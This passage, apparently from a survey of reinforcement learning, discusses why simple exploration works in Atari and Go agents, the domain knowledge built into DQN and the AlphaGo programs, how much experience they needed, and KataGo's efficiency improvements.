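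With 5 million steps per task, PPO solved 96 of the 155 sticky-action tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. On tasks that both algorithms in a pair solved, the rank correlation between their learning times was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN.

This is good evidence that random play followed by shallow lookahead is enough for most of what PPO and DQN achieve on these tasks. SQIRL had one advantage in the comparison, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 5 and searched for the best m on each task, but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They therefore present SQIRL as a tool for understanding, not as a practical competitor.

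DQN solved 117 of the deterministic tasks but only 76 of the sticky-action ones, while PPO solved about the same number of both. An agent now had to match the best possible average over 100 games, so one lucky game was no longer enough. DQN's drop supports the suspicion that some of its earlier successes on tasks without the property came from the lenient test.

### The limits of the explanation

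**Short episodes.** BRIDGE episodes last from 10 to 200 decisions. In most of the Atari tasks, each decision lasts half a second, compared with a fifteenth of a second in DQN, so the longest episodes cover 100 seconds of play. When BRIDGE includes the same game at several lengths, the effective horizon usually grows with episode length. The "lookahead" column below gives the smallest k for which random play's values are enough to play perfectly.

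| Task | Length of play | Lookahead needed | Upper bound on effective horizon | DQN's score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 seconds | 1 | 3.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Pong | 25 seconds | 13 | 19.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Pong | 50 seconds | 42 | 70.1 | −1 | 4 |
| Breakout | 10 seconds | 1 | 5.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Breakout | 25 seconds | 3 | 17.3 | 10 | 13 |
| Breakout | 50 seconds | 74 | 87.0 | 14 | 44 |
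| Freeway | 10 seconds | 1 | 7.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Freeway | 25 seconds | 1 | 8.1 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeway | 50 seconds | 39 | 55.4 | 12 | 13 |

Full games last several minutes, and in two of these three games DQN later played far better than a human. The theory is about when an agent can find a perfect policy, which is a much stricter standard than beating a human tester. In Freeway, DQN came within a point of perfect play with an effective horizon of 55, so a high score is possible even when the effective horizon is long.

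The team also compared GORP with PPO and DQN on longer games, using deterministic versions of the seven games in the 2013 DQN paper with episodes of up to 30 minutes. GORP beat both in two games and at least one of them in three more. This is impressive for an algorithm that stores only a list of actions, but in a deterministic game such a list can score well without any skill that would transfer to a slightly different game. The 2024 test is more convincing because SQIRL has to respond to what happens on the screen. In the standard full-length versions of six games, it beat both deep algorithms in three and lost to both in two.

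The theorems apply to GORP, SQIRL and some variants that resemble PPO and DQN more closely, but they don't cover DQN itself. The evidence for DQN is a correlation. Long tasks with rare rewards are hard for any algorithm that explores at random, so two such algorithms could fail on the same tasks without learning in the same way. The matching failures are therefore less informative than the matching successes.

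DQN also explores differently from SQIRL. After its first million decisions, it mostly follows its own greedy policy, so it gathers data about good play that random play would never reach. This may explain how DQN solves tasks where random play's values are misleading, and why it can keep improving in Breakout after the ball first gets behind the wall.

None of the BRIDGE tasks has an opponent that learns, so the results do not extend to AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play. In Go, judging positions by random play would be misleading because the opponent would play at random too. Suppose a move threatens to capture a large group, and exactly one reply refutes the threat. With 250 legal moves, a random opponent finds that reply immediately only 0.4% of the time, so random play overrates a threat that a good opponent would always refute. AlphaGo also evaluated positions by playing quick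 games to the end, but it chose the moves with a policy trained on human games and combined these rollouts with deeper search.

### Other accounts of why simple exploration works

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) is one of several recent papers whose explanations complement the effective horizon. It studies policies that choose whichever action most often preceded a good outcome in past experience. Such a policy does not account for choosing its later actions more carefully than the player who generated the experience. If that player acted at random, the policy comes close to choosing the action with the highest value under random play. The paper proposes that deep reinforcement learning approximates such a policy, which would give a theoretical reason for the pattern in BRIDGE. The small deterministic tasks with a long effective horizon were often those where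 this kind of policy was least self-consistent.

*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that epsilon-greedy can be efficient when an agent learns many sufficiently different tasks and shares policies among them. A policy for one task then brings the agent close to where it needs to be for another, and a few random actions get it the rest of the way. In the paper's experiments with simulated robots, the most useful sets of tasks resembled those that an automatic curriculum would choose. Salimans and Chen's method, which moved the starting point in Montezuma's Revenge backward a little at a time, works for a similar reason. The theory does not explain DQN's success, because DeepMind trained a separate network on each game.

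The effective horizon also assumes that exploration starts from uniformly random actions. This is true of DQN, whose epsilon begins at 1.0, but not of agents that start by following an untrained policy network. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) shows in a simple model that such a network gives similar actions in nearby states, so the agent initially moves in almost a straight line. This could help in a game like Freeway, but it could hurt when the agent must find a narrow passage. In a simulation with a wall and a small opening, trajectories from a fixed untrained network often missed the opening.

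### Guarantees for Q-learning with epsilon-greedy

The agent must reach a reward and then learn from it. The classical guarantee for Q-learning with a table does not bound how long learning takes. The theory has been much weaker when a neural network, or even a linear function, replaces the table.

In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) show that abrupt switches in the greedy policy can make epsilon-greedy Q-learning with linear functions oscillate between policies, or settle on different policies in different runs, possibly including the worst one. More exploration does not necessarily fix this, because the problem comes from the way the estimates and the data influence each other.

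*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) proves that when DQN uses epsilon-greedy exploration, the network's weights converge toward the correct ones, up to an error that shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, so halving the error takes four times as much data. A high epsilon allows learning to succeed from a wider range of starting weights, while a low epsilon makes it converge faster. This is a reason to start with a high epsilon and decrease it, as DQN does.

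The theorem assumes that some setting of the network's weights matches the optimal Q-function exactly, and that the initial weights are close enough to that setting. These are strong assumptions, and nobody can check either one for an Atari game, so the theorem supports the design of the epsilon schedule more than it explains DQN's success.

Later work has weakened the assumptions for simpler versions of the algorithm. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that the weights in linear Q-learning approach a bounded region at a known rate, contrary to the widespread belief that they may grow without limit. Their result is for an agent that mixes random and softmax actions, with a softmax temperature that adapts as the agent learns. Bounded weights can still produce a poor policy, so this result does not rule out the behavior that Gopalan and Thoppe describe.

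*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) examines tabular Q-learning in which the agent collects data with its own changing policy. The agent's estimates converge more slowly than they would under a fixed policy, such as a uniformly random one, because a partly greedy agent rarely visits many parts of the environment. However, the policy it uses while learning also becomes optimal, whereas a fixed policy does not improve.

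*Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) bounds both the learning time and the lost reward of ordinary Q-learning under two simple exploration rules, softmax and a smoothed epsilon-greedy that mixes uniformly random actions with softmax ones. The paper describes these as the first such guarantees for standard Q-learning without added optimism. Dann and colleagues had already bounded the lost reward under epsilon-greedy in 2022, but for an algorithm that refits its Q-function to all past data before every episode, which DQN does not do.

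## The knowledge built into the Atari and Go systems

In the Atari work, the designers chose many of the actions, rewards and horizons that exploration theory takes as given, and their choices change how much there is to explore. Ten seconds of play is 600 frames, and with 18 possible actions at every frame there are about 10^753 action sequences. If the agent chooses an action only every fourth frame, there are about 10^188, and if, in addition, only four of the actions do anything, there are about 10^90. That is still too many to try, but a short run of random actions is far more likely to do something useful. The Go programs received other kinds of help, above all the exact rules of the game.

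### Frame skip

*Frame skip* is the practice of holding each action for several frames. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) explains that DQN's designers used it mainly to save computation. Later experiments showed that it also helps agents learn better policies, in some games even when actions last as long as 180 frames.

Repeating each action for several frames makes random actions travel further. Suppose a random player moves a paddle one pixel left or right per frame. If it picks a new direction every frame, it typically ends up about 8 pixels from its starting point after a second. If it holds each direction for four frames, the distance is about 15 pixels, and for 30 frames it is about 42. DQN repeats each action for four frames, so its random actions are already a little persistent without the refinements that Dabney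 and colleagues added.

Frame skip also reduces the number of decisions between an action and a later reward. If DQN made a decision at every frame with the same discount factor, a reward seven seconds away would count for less than 2% of its value instead of about 35%.

*Utilizing Skipped Frames in Action Repeats via Pseudo-Actions* (2021) describes another benefit of action repeats, a larger *action gap*. This is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A longer repeat makes the choice of action matter more, so small errors in the network are less likely to reverse the ranking of the two actions, which is what happens in policy churn. The paper compared repeats of one, four and eight steps on several control tasks, including Breakout and Freeway. Repeats helped on every task except a pendulum. The agents also learned from the frames inside each repeat, so the size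 of the benefit may differ for plain DQN.

The cost is that the agent cannot react during the repeat. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues measure this with a task's *price of inertia*, the most that a single unwanted repetition can lose:

Δ = max [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a²) ]

Here Q(s, a) and Q(s, a²) are the values of taking action a once and twice, respectively, and then playing perfectly, and the maximum is over all states and actions. If the repetition carries an agent one step past its goal, the agent turns back and collects the reward two steps late, which reduces the reward's value by about 2% at a discount factor of 0.99. An agent carried off a ledge may lose all of the reward. They use Δ to bound the total loss from repeating actions, and show that the shorter horizon can more than offset this loss.

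Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, tried skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames on six games. They trained networks by evolution instead of Q-learning. The table shows the best skip in each game, its score after 200 generations, and DQN's 2013 score.

| Game | Best skip (frames) | Evolved network | DQN (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
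| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 | 581 |
| Q\*bert | 20 | 3,380 | 1,952 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 | 1,705 |
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 | 4,092 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34 | 168 |
| Pong | 0 | 15 | 20 |

In Seaquest, the best agents used a frame skip of 180, which means they made one decision every three seconds. In Breakout, agents with that skip always scored zero, because blocking a ball takes fine control. Braylan and colleagues think long actions helped in the other games partly because they led to more varied behavior. The scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because each is an average over five runs of the highest total that any network reached in a single game, and the emulator was deterministic. With a skip of 180, a game of 50,000 frames contains fewer than 280 decisions, so a network could score well with a short, lucky sequence of actions.

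*Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) used Q-learning but gave the network the console's memory instead of the screen. Breakout scores were slightly worse with a frame skip of 8 than with 4. In Seaquest, two networks scored 2,064 and 2,284 with a skip of 8, and 2,093 and 2,044 with a skip of 30, so choosing an action only twice a second made little difference.

DQN's four-frame action repeat is thus a compromise. It is short enough for games that need quick reactions and long enough for random actions to carry the agent some distance, but it is too short for the best exploration in several other games. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) proposes letting the agent choose between a short and a long repeat for each action. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues report that a later algorithm with a wider choice of durations improved scores significantly in many Atari games.

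### Built-in assumptions about the screen

DQN's merged frames and its stack of four observations also reflect knowledge of the console and its games. Merging restores objects that flicker from one frame to the next, which human players never noticed because old television screens faded slowly. The 2013 agent did not merge frames, and at its usual frame skip it would have missed the lasers in Space Invaders, so its designers shortened the skip for that game alone. Merging frames in every game made this exception unnecessary.

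The convolutional network assumes that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of DQN's success came from such assumptions and how much from the features it learned. They took a linear learner, with epsilon-greedy exploration, and built the assumptions into fixed features one at a time:

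- *Relative position.* A feature records, for example, that there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen.
- *Motion.* Similar features compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier.
- *Objects.* The program groups neighboring pixels of the same color into blobs and uses the positions of the blobs instead of the pixels.

Each version trained for 200 million frames, as DQN did, with 24 runs per game. The last column gives DQN's 2015 scores.

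| Game | Relative position | With motion | With motion and objects | DQN (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Breakout | 7 | 15 | 47 | 401 |
| Q\*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 | 10,596 |
| Seaquest | 1,366 | 1,637 | 1,664 | 5,286 |
| Space Invaders | 505 | 583 | 723 | 1,976 |

Adding motion raised the average score in 40 of 49 games. DQN was far ahead in some games, such as Breakout, but across all 49 the full linear learner came close. Its median run beat DQN's score in 21 games, and its best run beat it in 32. The scores can't be compared exactly, because DeepMind reported only one training run per game and used the best network found during training, while Liang and colleagues used their learner as it stood at the end of training. The results suggest that in many games the general form of DQN's features mattered more than the particular features it learned.

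Features that ignore absolute position reduce the exploration an agent needs, because it can apply what it learns from one success elsewhere on the screen. If a random action makes the paddle hit the ball on the left, an agent with position-specific features learns only about the left side and must hit the ball by chance again on the right. An agent whose features encode the ball's position relative to the paddle learns about both sides from the first hit, so it can learn the same skill from far fewer chance successes.

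### Rewards, lives and actions

During training, DQN replaces each reward with −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. Machado and colleagues explain that reward sizes vary widely across games and that a common scale makes it easier to find settings that work for every game. Earlier agents divided every reward by the first nonzero reward they received.

Clipping prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost earns at least 20 times as many points as eating a dot, but DQN receives a reward of 1 for either. Clipping probably also favors epsilon-greedy exploration, since an easily found reward counts as much as a large one that takes a long plan to reach. DeepMind's ablations did not include a version without clipping, so its effect on DQN's scores is uncertain.

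In most Atari games the player has several lives. During DQN's training, losing a life ended the episode, although test games continued until the last life. Suppose catching the ball in Breakout is worth 17, while missing it is worth 15 because scoring resumes with the next ball. The gap is only 2. If a lost life ends the episode, the target for a miss includes no future rewards, so the miss is worth 0 and the gap is 17. With the larger gap, the agent learns much sooner which random actions were mistakes.

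Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, trained their own version of DQN with and without this signal. In Breakout, the agent with the signal improved much faster. The agent without it caught up about halfway through training, but its scores varied more. In Seaquest, the agent with the signal did significantly better throughout. Roderick and colleagues called the signal essential for matching DeepMind's results.

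The life-loss signal can also discourage useful risks. An agent that expects no reward after losing a life has little reason to try a dangerous jump. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, which used an exploration bonus, scored about eight times as much on Montezuma's Revenge when losing a life did not end the episode. Machado and colleagues advise against using the signal because it is game-specific information and its benefit is doubtful.

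The choice also makes comparisons between agents unreliable. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, list four agents, including DQN and Rainbow, whose published versions all used the life-loss signal. In their tests, the signal could change scores dramatically, though it affected DQN less than its successors. *Beyond The Rainbow* tested a newer variant, which tells the learner about a lost life without restarting the game, and concluded that results with and without it are not comparable.

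DQN also received a list of the actions that have a distinct effect in each game. With ε at 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance of randomly choosing a particular action at each decision if there are four actions, and a 0.56% chance if there are 18. Liang and colleagues criticized the list as game-specific knowledge, but when they gave their linear learner all 18 actions, it did slightly better against DQN than it had with the shorter list. They suggest that redundant actions may help exploration in some games, so the shorter list may not have been much of an advantage.

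The last form of built-in knowledge was the settings, such as the learning rate, which DeepMind chose on five games and then used on all 49. A random player scores some points in all five, so if DeepMind also tuned the exploration schedule on them, the tuning favored a schedule that works where rewards are easy to find. Machado and colleagues recommend tuning on some games and testing on others, and note that later researchers often tuned on the whole benchmark, or even separately for each game.

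### What the Go programs received

AlphaGo had the most knowledge built in. Its policy network learned from millions of human positions and received each position as 48 grids of numbers. Only three of these grids showed the stones and empty points. Others gave the number of empty points next to each group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a *ladder*, a forced chase across the board, would succeed. Hand-written code computed these features, so the network did not need to discover basic tactics. The rollouts also used hand-defined local patterns to choose moves.

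AlphaGo Zero's network received 17 grids, which show the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is. The 2017 paper lists the domain knowledge that remained:

- *The rules.* The program knows which moves are legal, what position follows each move and who has won. The search uses these to simulate play.
- *A scoring method* that gives a clear result for any final position, even if the players stop before settling who owns which territory.
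- *The shape of the board.* The input is a 19 by 19 image, which suits a convolutional network.
- *Symmetry.* A Go position keeps its meaning if someone rotates or reflects the board, so each position yields eight training examples. The program also always sees the board from the point of view of the player to move.

The rules matter most for exploration, since they let the search test a move before the program plays it.

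The later programs gave up still more:

| Kind of knowledge | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | yes | no | no | no |
| Hand-made tactical features | yes | no | no | no |
| Board symmetries | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rules inside the search | yes | yes | yes | only the legal moves in the current position |
| Network shaped to fit the board or screen | yes | yes | yes | yes |
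| Tree search | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### What changed without human games

The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The team concluded that learning without human data takes only a few more hours and reaches a much higher level of play.

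This experiment compares self-play with imitation alone, whereas AlphaGo had used both. The closest comparison with a system that combined them is AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 11 games to 89. Master also kept the hand-made features, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the human data.

The comparison with AlphaGo Lee is even less controlled. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) points out that AlphaGo Zero played far better after 40 days of training than its predecessor had after months. But AlphaGo Zero's network was also much better designed. In the AlphaGo Zero team's own tests, a newer type of convolutional network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, compared with a total gap of 1,446 points between the two programs. So there is strong evidence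 that human games were unnecessary, but much weaker evidence that dropping them made the program stronger.

### Marcus's argument

The AlphaGo Zero paper described its program as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputes this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats any mind or program as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience.

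By this standard AlphaGo Zero had a lot built in. Its programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the shape of the board and the use of symmetry. People also decided when each piece was appropriate, for example by leaving out symmetry for chess. Plaat's history supports the point about search. Combining search with a function that evaluates positions goes back to a chess design that Alan Turing published in 1952, and Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006.

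Marcus considers DQN closer to a blank slate. It was not given the rules, and it had no game-specific representation beyond the pixels, score and joystick, no symmetry tricks and no tree search. He suspects that the same agent would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure. He does not test this, but the report on AlphaGo Zero contains some evidence for it, since the final network played more than 2,000 Elo points worse without search.

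Marcus also argues that success in Go, chess and shogi shows the method works for two-player games with no hidden information or randomness, but gives no reason to expect it to work on very different problems.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as built-in knowledge. The AlphaGo Zero team claimed to use no knowledge of the *domain* beyond the rules, and listed what it did use. Marcus also counts general methods such as tree search as innate. Both could be right, since a program can start with little knowledge of Go without being a blank slate.

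### The reply, and MuZero as a test

Defenders of the programs reply that each one was given less knowledge than the last and played better. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of the developers, makes this case in Sequoia Capital's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, AlphaZero, which extended to other games, and MuZero, which succeeded without being given the rules. The trend began before DeepMind's work. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* recounts that Go programmers had already been replacing hand-written rollout heuristics with ones learned from data.

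MuZero is the best test of both positions because it came after Marcus's paper. In 2018 Marcus predicted that a system that could play both board games and video games whose rules it wasn't given would probably need "a broader set of innate machinery" than DQN or AlphaZero had. A year later MuZero matched or exceeded AlphaZero at Go and set a new record on Atari.

The result supports each side in part. MuZero has less built-in knowledge of any particular game than AlphaZero does, as the reply predicts. But it keeps the tree search and adds a learned model with three parts, so it has more of what Marcus calls built-in algorithms, as he expected. Nobody in this line of work has achieved superhuman play at Go after removing the search.

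Marcus also thought tree search was of little value for Atari, where short-term tactics work well. MuZero's results mostly support this view, since the trained agent played well with almost no search, although the Ms. Pac-Man experiment suggests that search can still help during training.

MuZero searches without the rules of the game, but its self-play still uses them to determine the result of each move and the winner. In Atari, it also kept the frame stacking and four-frame action repeats of earlier agents. When rewards are very rare, an exact simulator is more useful than a learned one. The first version of Go-Explore, for example, could restore saved emulator states and did well on Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored zero.

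### Where the AlphaGo recipe worked later

In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), traces AlphaGo's influence on later scientific work. He describes AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, as AlphaGo's most direct descendant. For AlphaProof and two other successes, a computer can check a proposed answer exactly and with little computation.

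AlphaTensor (2022) adapted AlphaZero to a single-player game in which each move adds one multiplication to a method for multiplying two matrices. The game ends when the moves add up to the right answer, and the aim is to use as few moves as possible. For 4 by 4 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, it found a method that uses 47 multiplications, compared with the previous best of 49. DeepMind also trained it on artificial problems with known solutions, which are easy to produce by choosing random moves and adding them up.

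AlphaDev (2023) built short programs one machine instruction at a time and was rewarded for correct output and speed. Its routine for sorting three numbers takes 17 instructions instead of 18. Three numbers can be in only 13 orders, counting ties, so it is easy to check such a routine on every case.

**Olympiad proofs.** AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker alone is little help with exploration, because almost every random attempt at a hard theorem fails and earns no reward. DeepMind trained AlphaProof on tens of millions of formal problems of varying difficulty, most of them translated automatically from ordinary mathematical text. AlphaProof also started from a language model trained on human writing, so it relied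 on human data, which AlphaGo Zero had stopped using.

In 2021, Google researchers described a reinforcement learning agent that places the large blocks of a computer chip one at a time. Unlike AlphaGo, it has no opponent and no tree search. It also has no exact check, since its reward is a quick estimate based on wire length and crowding, while a full evaluation with engineering software takes hours. Outside researchers questioned whether the method was better than older software, and Google rejected the criticism. By contrast, anyone can confirm that AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications give the right answer by multiplying them out.

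## How much experience the systems needed

Built-in knowledge reduced what the programs had to discover, but they still played far more than any person could. The published figures are hard to compare because Atari papers count frames or decisions and Go papers count games.

### Atari budgets in hours of play

DQN made 50 million decisions per game, each covering four frames, for a total of 200 million frames. At the console's 60 frames per second, that is about 926 hours of play. The human tester practiced each game for about two hours, so DQN had about 460 times as much experience. Across all 49 games, DQN played more than five years of game time.

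Most later agents kept the budget of 200 million frames, but some used much more. All figures below are for a single game.

| Agent | Frames | Time at normal speed | Multiple of the tester's two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k agents (described below) | 400,000 | 1.85 hours | 0.9 |
| DQN, Rainbow, Beyond the Rainbow | 200 million | 39 days | 460 |
| MEME | 390 million | 75 days | 900 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 1.97 billion | 1 year | 4,600 |
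| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 46,000 |
| R2D2, as Dabney and colleagues trained it | 30 billion | 15.9 years | 69,000 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 47.5 years | 208,000 |

MuZero collected a decade of play in half a day by running many copies of the emulator in parallel. Playing faster than normal speed does not require a large laboratory. Clark and colleagues trained their agent with memory on 200 million frames within a day on one high-end desktop PC, which is at least 39 times normal speed, including the time the network spent learning.

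When experience is this easy to generate, designers have little reason to use it sparingly. DQN trained on each transition about eight times, whereas MuZero's standard Atari setup drew about one training sample for every ten positions it recorded. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested a more data-efficient version, MuZero Reanalyze, which searches old positions again with the newest network and learns from the improved results. With 200 million frames, a hundredth of what the standard version used, it reached a median human-normalized score of 731%, more than a third of the standard version's 2,041%.

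### Self-play games and professional lifetimes

The first AlphaGo spent most of its training time on human games. According to Silver and colleagues, its policy network learned from human moves for three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). Reinforcement learning by self-play then took one day and 1.28 million games. The value network took another week and more than 30 million games.

AlphaGo Zero replaced the human games with self-play, and AlphaZero kept that approach with much more hardware. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer Go run than the 2017 preprint did. Facebook's ELF OpenGo was an open replication of the method. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports the hardware used for both ELF OpenGo and Wu's own program, KataGo.

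For comparison, a professional Go player who played five serious games every day for 50 years would play about 91,000 games. Five a day is a generous assumption, since one tournament game can fill a day.

| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Main hardware | Professional lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 31 million | 4 weeks, 3 of them on human moves | 50 GPUs | 340 |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 64 GPUs for the network, plus self-play machines | 54 |
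| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million | 40 days | as above | 320 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million | 13 days | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 16 for the network | 1,500 |
| ELF OpenGo | 20 million | about 2 weeks | 2,000 GPUs | 220 |
| KataGo | 4.2 million | 19 days | about 27 GPUs | 46 |

(A TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks.)

The short training times can mislead because many machines ran at once. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds for each self-play move. If a game lasts 200 moves, 4.9 million games would take one machine more than 12 years, so around 1,500 machines must have been playing at once to finish in three days. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, but its 5,000 chips did more than two years of work for one chip in that time. AlphaZero's full 13-day Go run comes to 178 chip-years if all the chips ran throughout. Wu estimates 41 chip-years, which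 would mean the chips were busy for only about three of the 13 days.

The number of games also leaves out the moves simulated during search. At 1,600 simulations per move and 200 moves per game, AlphaGo Zero's short run involved about 1.6 trillion simulated moves into new positions, on top of the roughly one billion it played. A professional also imagines positions that never arise, but far fewer than 1,600 per move.

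A Go professional also learns from teachers, books and other people's games. Silver and colleagues point out that humankind built up its knowledge of Go over thousands of years and millions of games. AlphaGo Zero had none of this knowledge, yet after 36 hours of training, or about 2.5 million games if it played at a steady rate, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Its experience can therefore reasonably be compared with the whole history of Go as well as with one player's career, and next to that history its millions of games look much less excessive.

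The number of training games has not fallen since then, but the cost of training has. Ataraxos plays Stratego, a board game in which each player's pieces are hidden from the opponent. It learned from about 163 million self-play games, more than any of the Go programs above, yet its designers put the cost at a few thousand dollars. A program that searches only during matches can choose each training move with one pass through its network, so its training games take far less computation than AlphaGo Zero's. The number of games a program needed is therefore a poor guide to what its training cost.

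### How KataGo reduced the cost

KataGo is the best evidence that AlphaZero's method was wasteful. Like AlphaZero, it starts from random play and uses no human games. It surpassed ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, roughly one-fiftieth of the 74 that ELF used. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both sides ran 1,600 simulations per move.

Wu kept AlphaZero's training loop and changed several parts of it. Four of the changes would work in other games.

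**Varying the length of the search.** Each game gives the value network only one result to learn from, the winner, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy network learns from every searched position, but it needs long searches because the results of a short one rarely differ from the network's own predictions. AlphaZero compromised by using the same number of simulations for every move. KataGo runs a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a fast one on the rest, and records only the fully searched positions for training. At the start of training, a full search uses 600 simulations and a fast one 100, for an average of 225 per move, compared with 1,600 for ELF.

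**Forced simulations and pruned targets.** This is a change to exploration. AlphaZero's noise sometimes suggests a good move that looks bad on the first try, and the search then abandons it. KataGo guarantees each move that the search has tried at least

√(2 × P × ΣN)

simulations, where P is the move's prior after the noise and ΣN is the number of simulations so far. If the noise has raised a move's prior to 0.1075, as in the earlier example, the rule guarantees about five of the first 100 simulations. An ordinary search would have used about two if the move looked bad.

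Most randomly suggested moves are bad, but AlphaZero trains its network to imitate the search's visit counts, including the visits wasted on those moves. KataGo subtracts the extra visits before training unless the search found that the move was good, so it can explore more without training its network to choose moves just because they were explored. It also turns the noise off during fast searches, so three quarters of its moves involve no such exploration.

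A convolutional layer computes each point's output from a small neighborhood around it. KataGo adds layers that compute averages and maximums over the whole board and pass them to every point, so a fight in one corner can affect the choice of moves in another.

KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's reply to its move. KataGo never uses this prediction in play, but the extra task helps the network learn more from each position.

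The other two changes are specific to Go. KataGo learns to predict the winning margin and who will own each point at the end of the game. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, KataGo's network learns which points it got wrong, whereas AlphaZero's learns only that the position was lost. KataGo also receives a few hand-made inputs like those AlphaGo had and uses two small shortcuts that end games sooner.

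Wu removed these changes one at a time in training runs of about two days. The last column shows how much longer the weakened program had to train to reach the same strength.

| Change removed | Useful beyond Go? | Loss in Elo rating | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the length of the search | yes | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced simulations and pruned targets | yes | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Information from the whole board | yes | 176 | 1.60 times |
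| Predicting the opponent's reply | yes | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | no | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Hand-made inputs and shortcuts | no | 161 | 1.55 times |

Multiplying the factors gives 3.6 for the four general changes, 2.6 for the two that depend on Go, and 9.1 for all six. The general changes mattered somewhat more, though knowledge of Go cut the training needed by more than half. The better exploration rule gave the smallest gain of the six, but the experiment compared it with AlphaZero's noise rather than with no noise, so it cannot show how much exploration matters overall.

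A factor of 9.1 is well short of 50. Wu thinks the short runs understate the gains, because several changes were still becoming more useful when the runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. KataGo also started with a small network and moved to larger ones during training, but the table does not show separately how much computation this saved. By Wu's formula, the last network took about 24 times as much computation to run as the first.

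Even with these savings, further gains in strength took much more computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks had used more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the run that beat ELF. The savings also do not automatically carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model but warns that a division of effort that suits long Go games may not suit chess.

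### Atari in two hours

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent about as much practice as the human tester had. The agent makes 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or 400,000 frames and 1.85 hours of play per game.

DQN would learn almost nothing under these conditions. Its epsilon falls from 1 to 0.1 over a million decisions, so epsilon would still be 0.91 when the budget ran out. An agent for this benchmark has to rely on its estimates much sooner. It also has to learn more from each decision, which designers have achieved in three main ways.

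**A learned model.** EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a version of MuZero for small budgets. It reached a median human-normalized score of 109% and a mean of 194%, close to DQN's level with one five-hundredth of the data. Ye and colleagues made three changes:

- They trained the model so that the next state it predicts matches the state the network computes from the real next screen.
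- They had it predict the total reward over several steps, because the exact frame on which a point arrives is hard to predict.
- They recalculated the learning targets for old data with the current model.

The first change helped most. All three improve what the agent learns from its data, and none of them sends it to new places.

DreamerV3 also learns a model, but it trains its policy on imagined play instead of using search. Its median score on the benchmark was 49%. TWISTER, a similar agent from 2025, had a reported mean score of 162%, a record at the time for agents without search.

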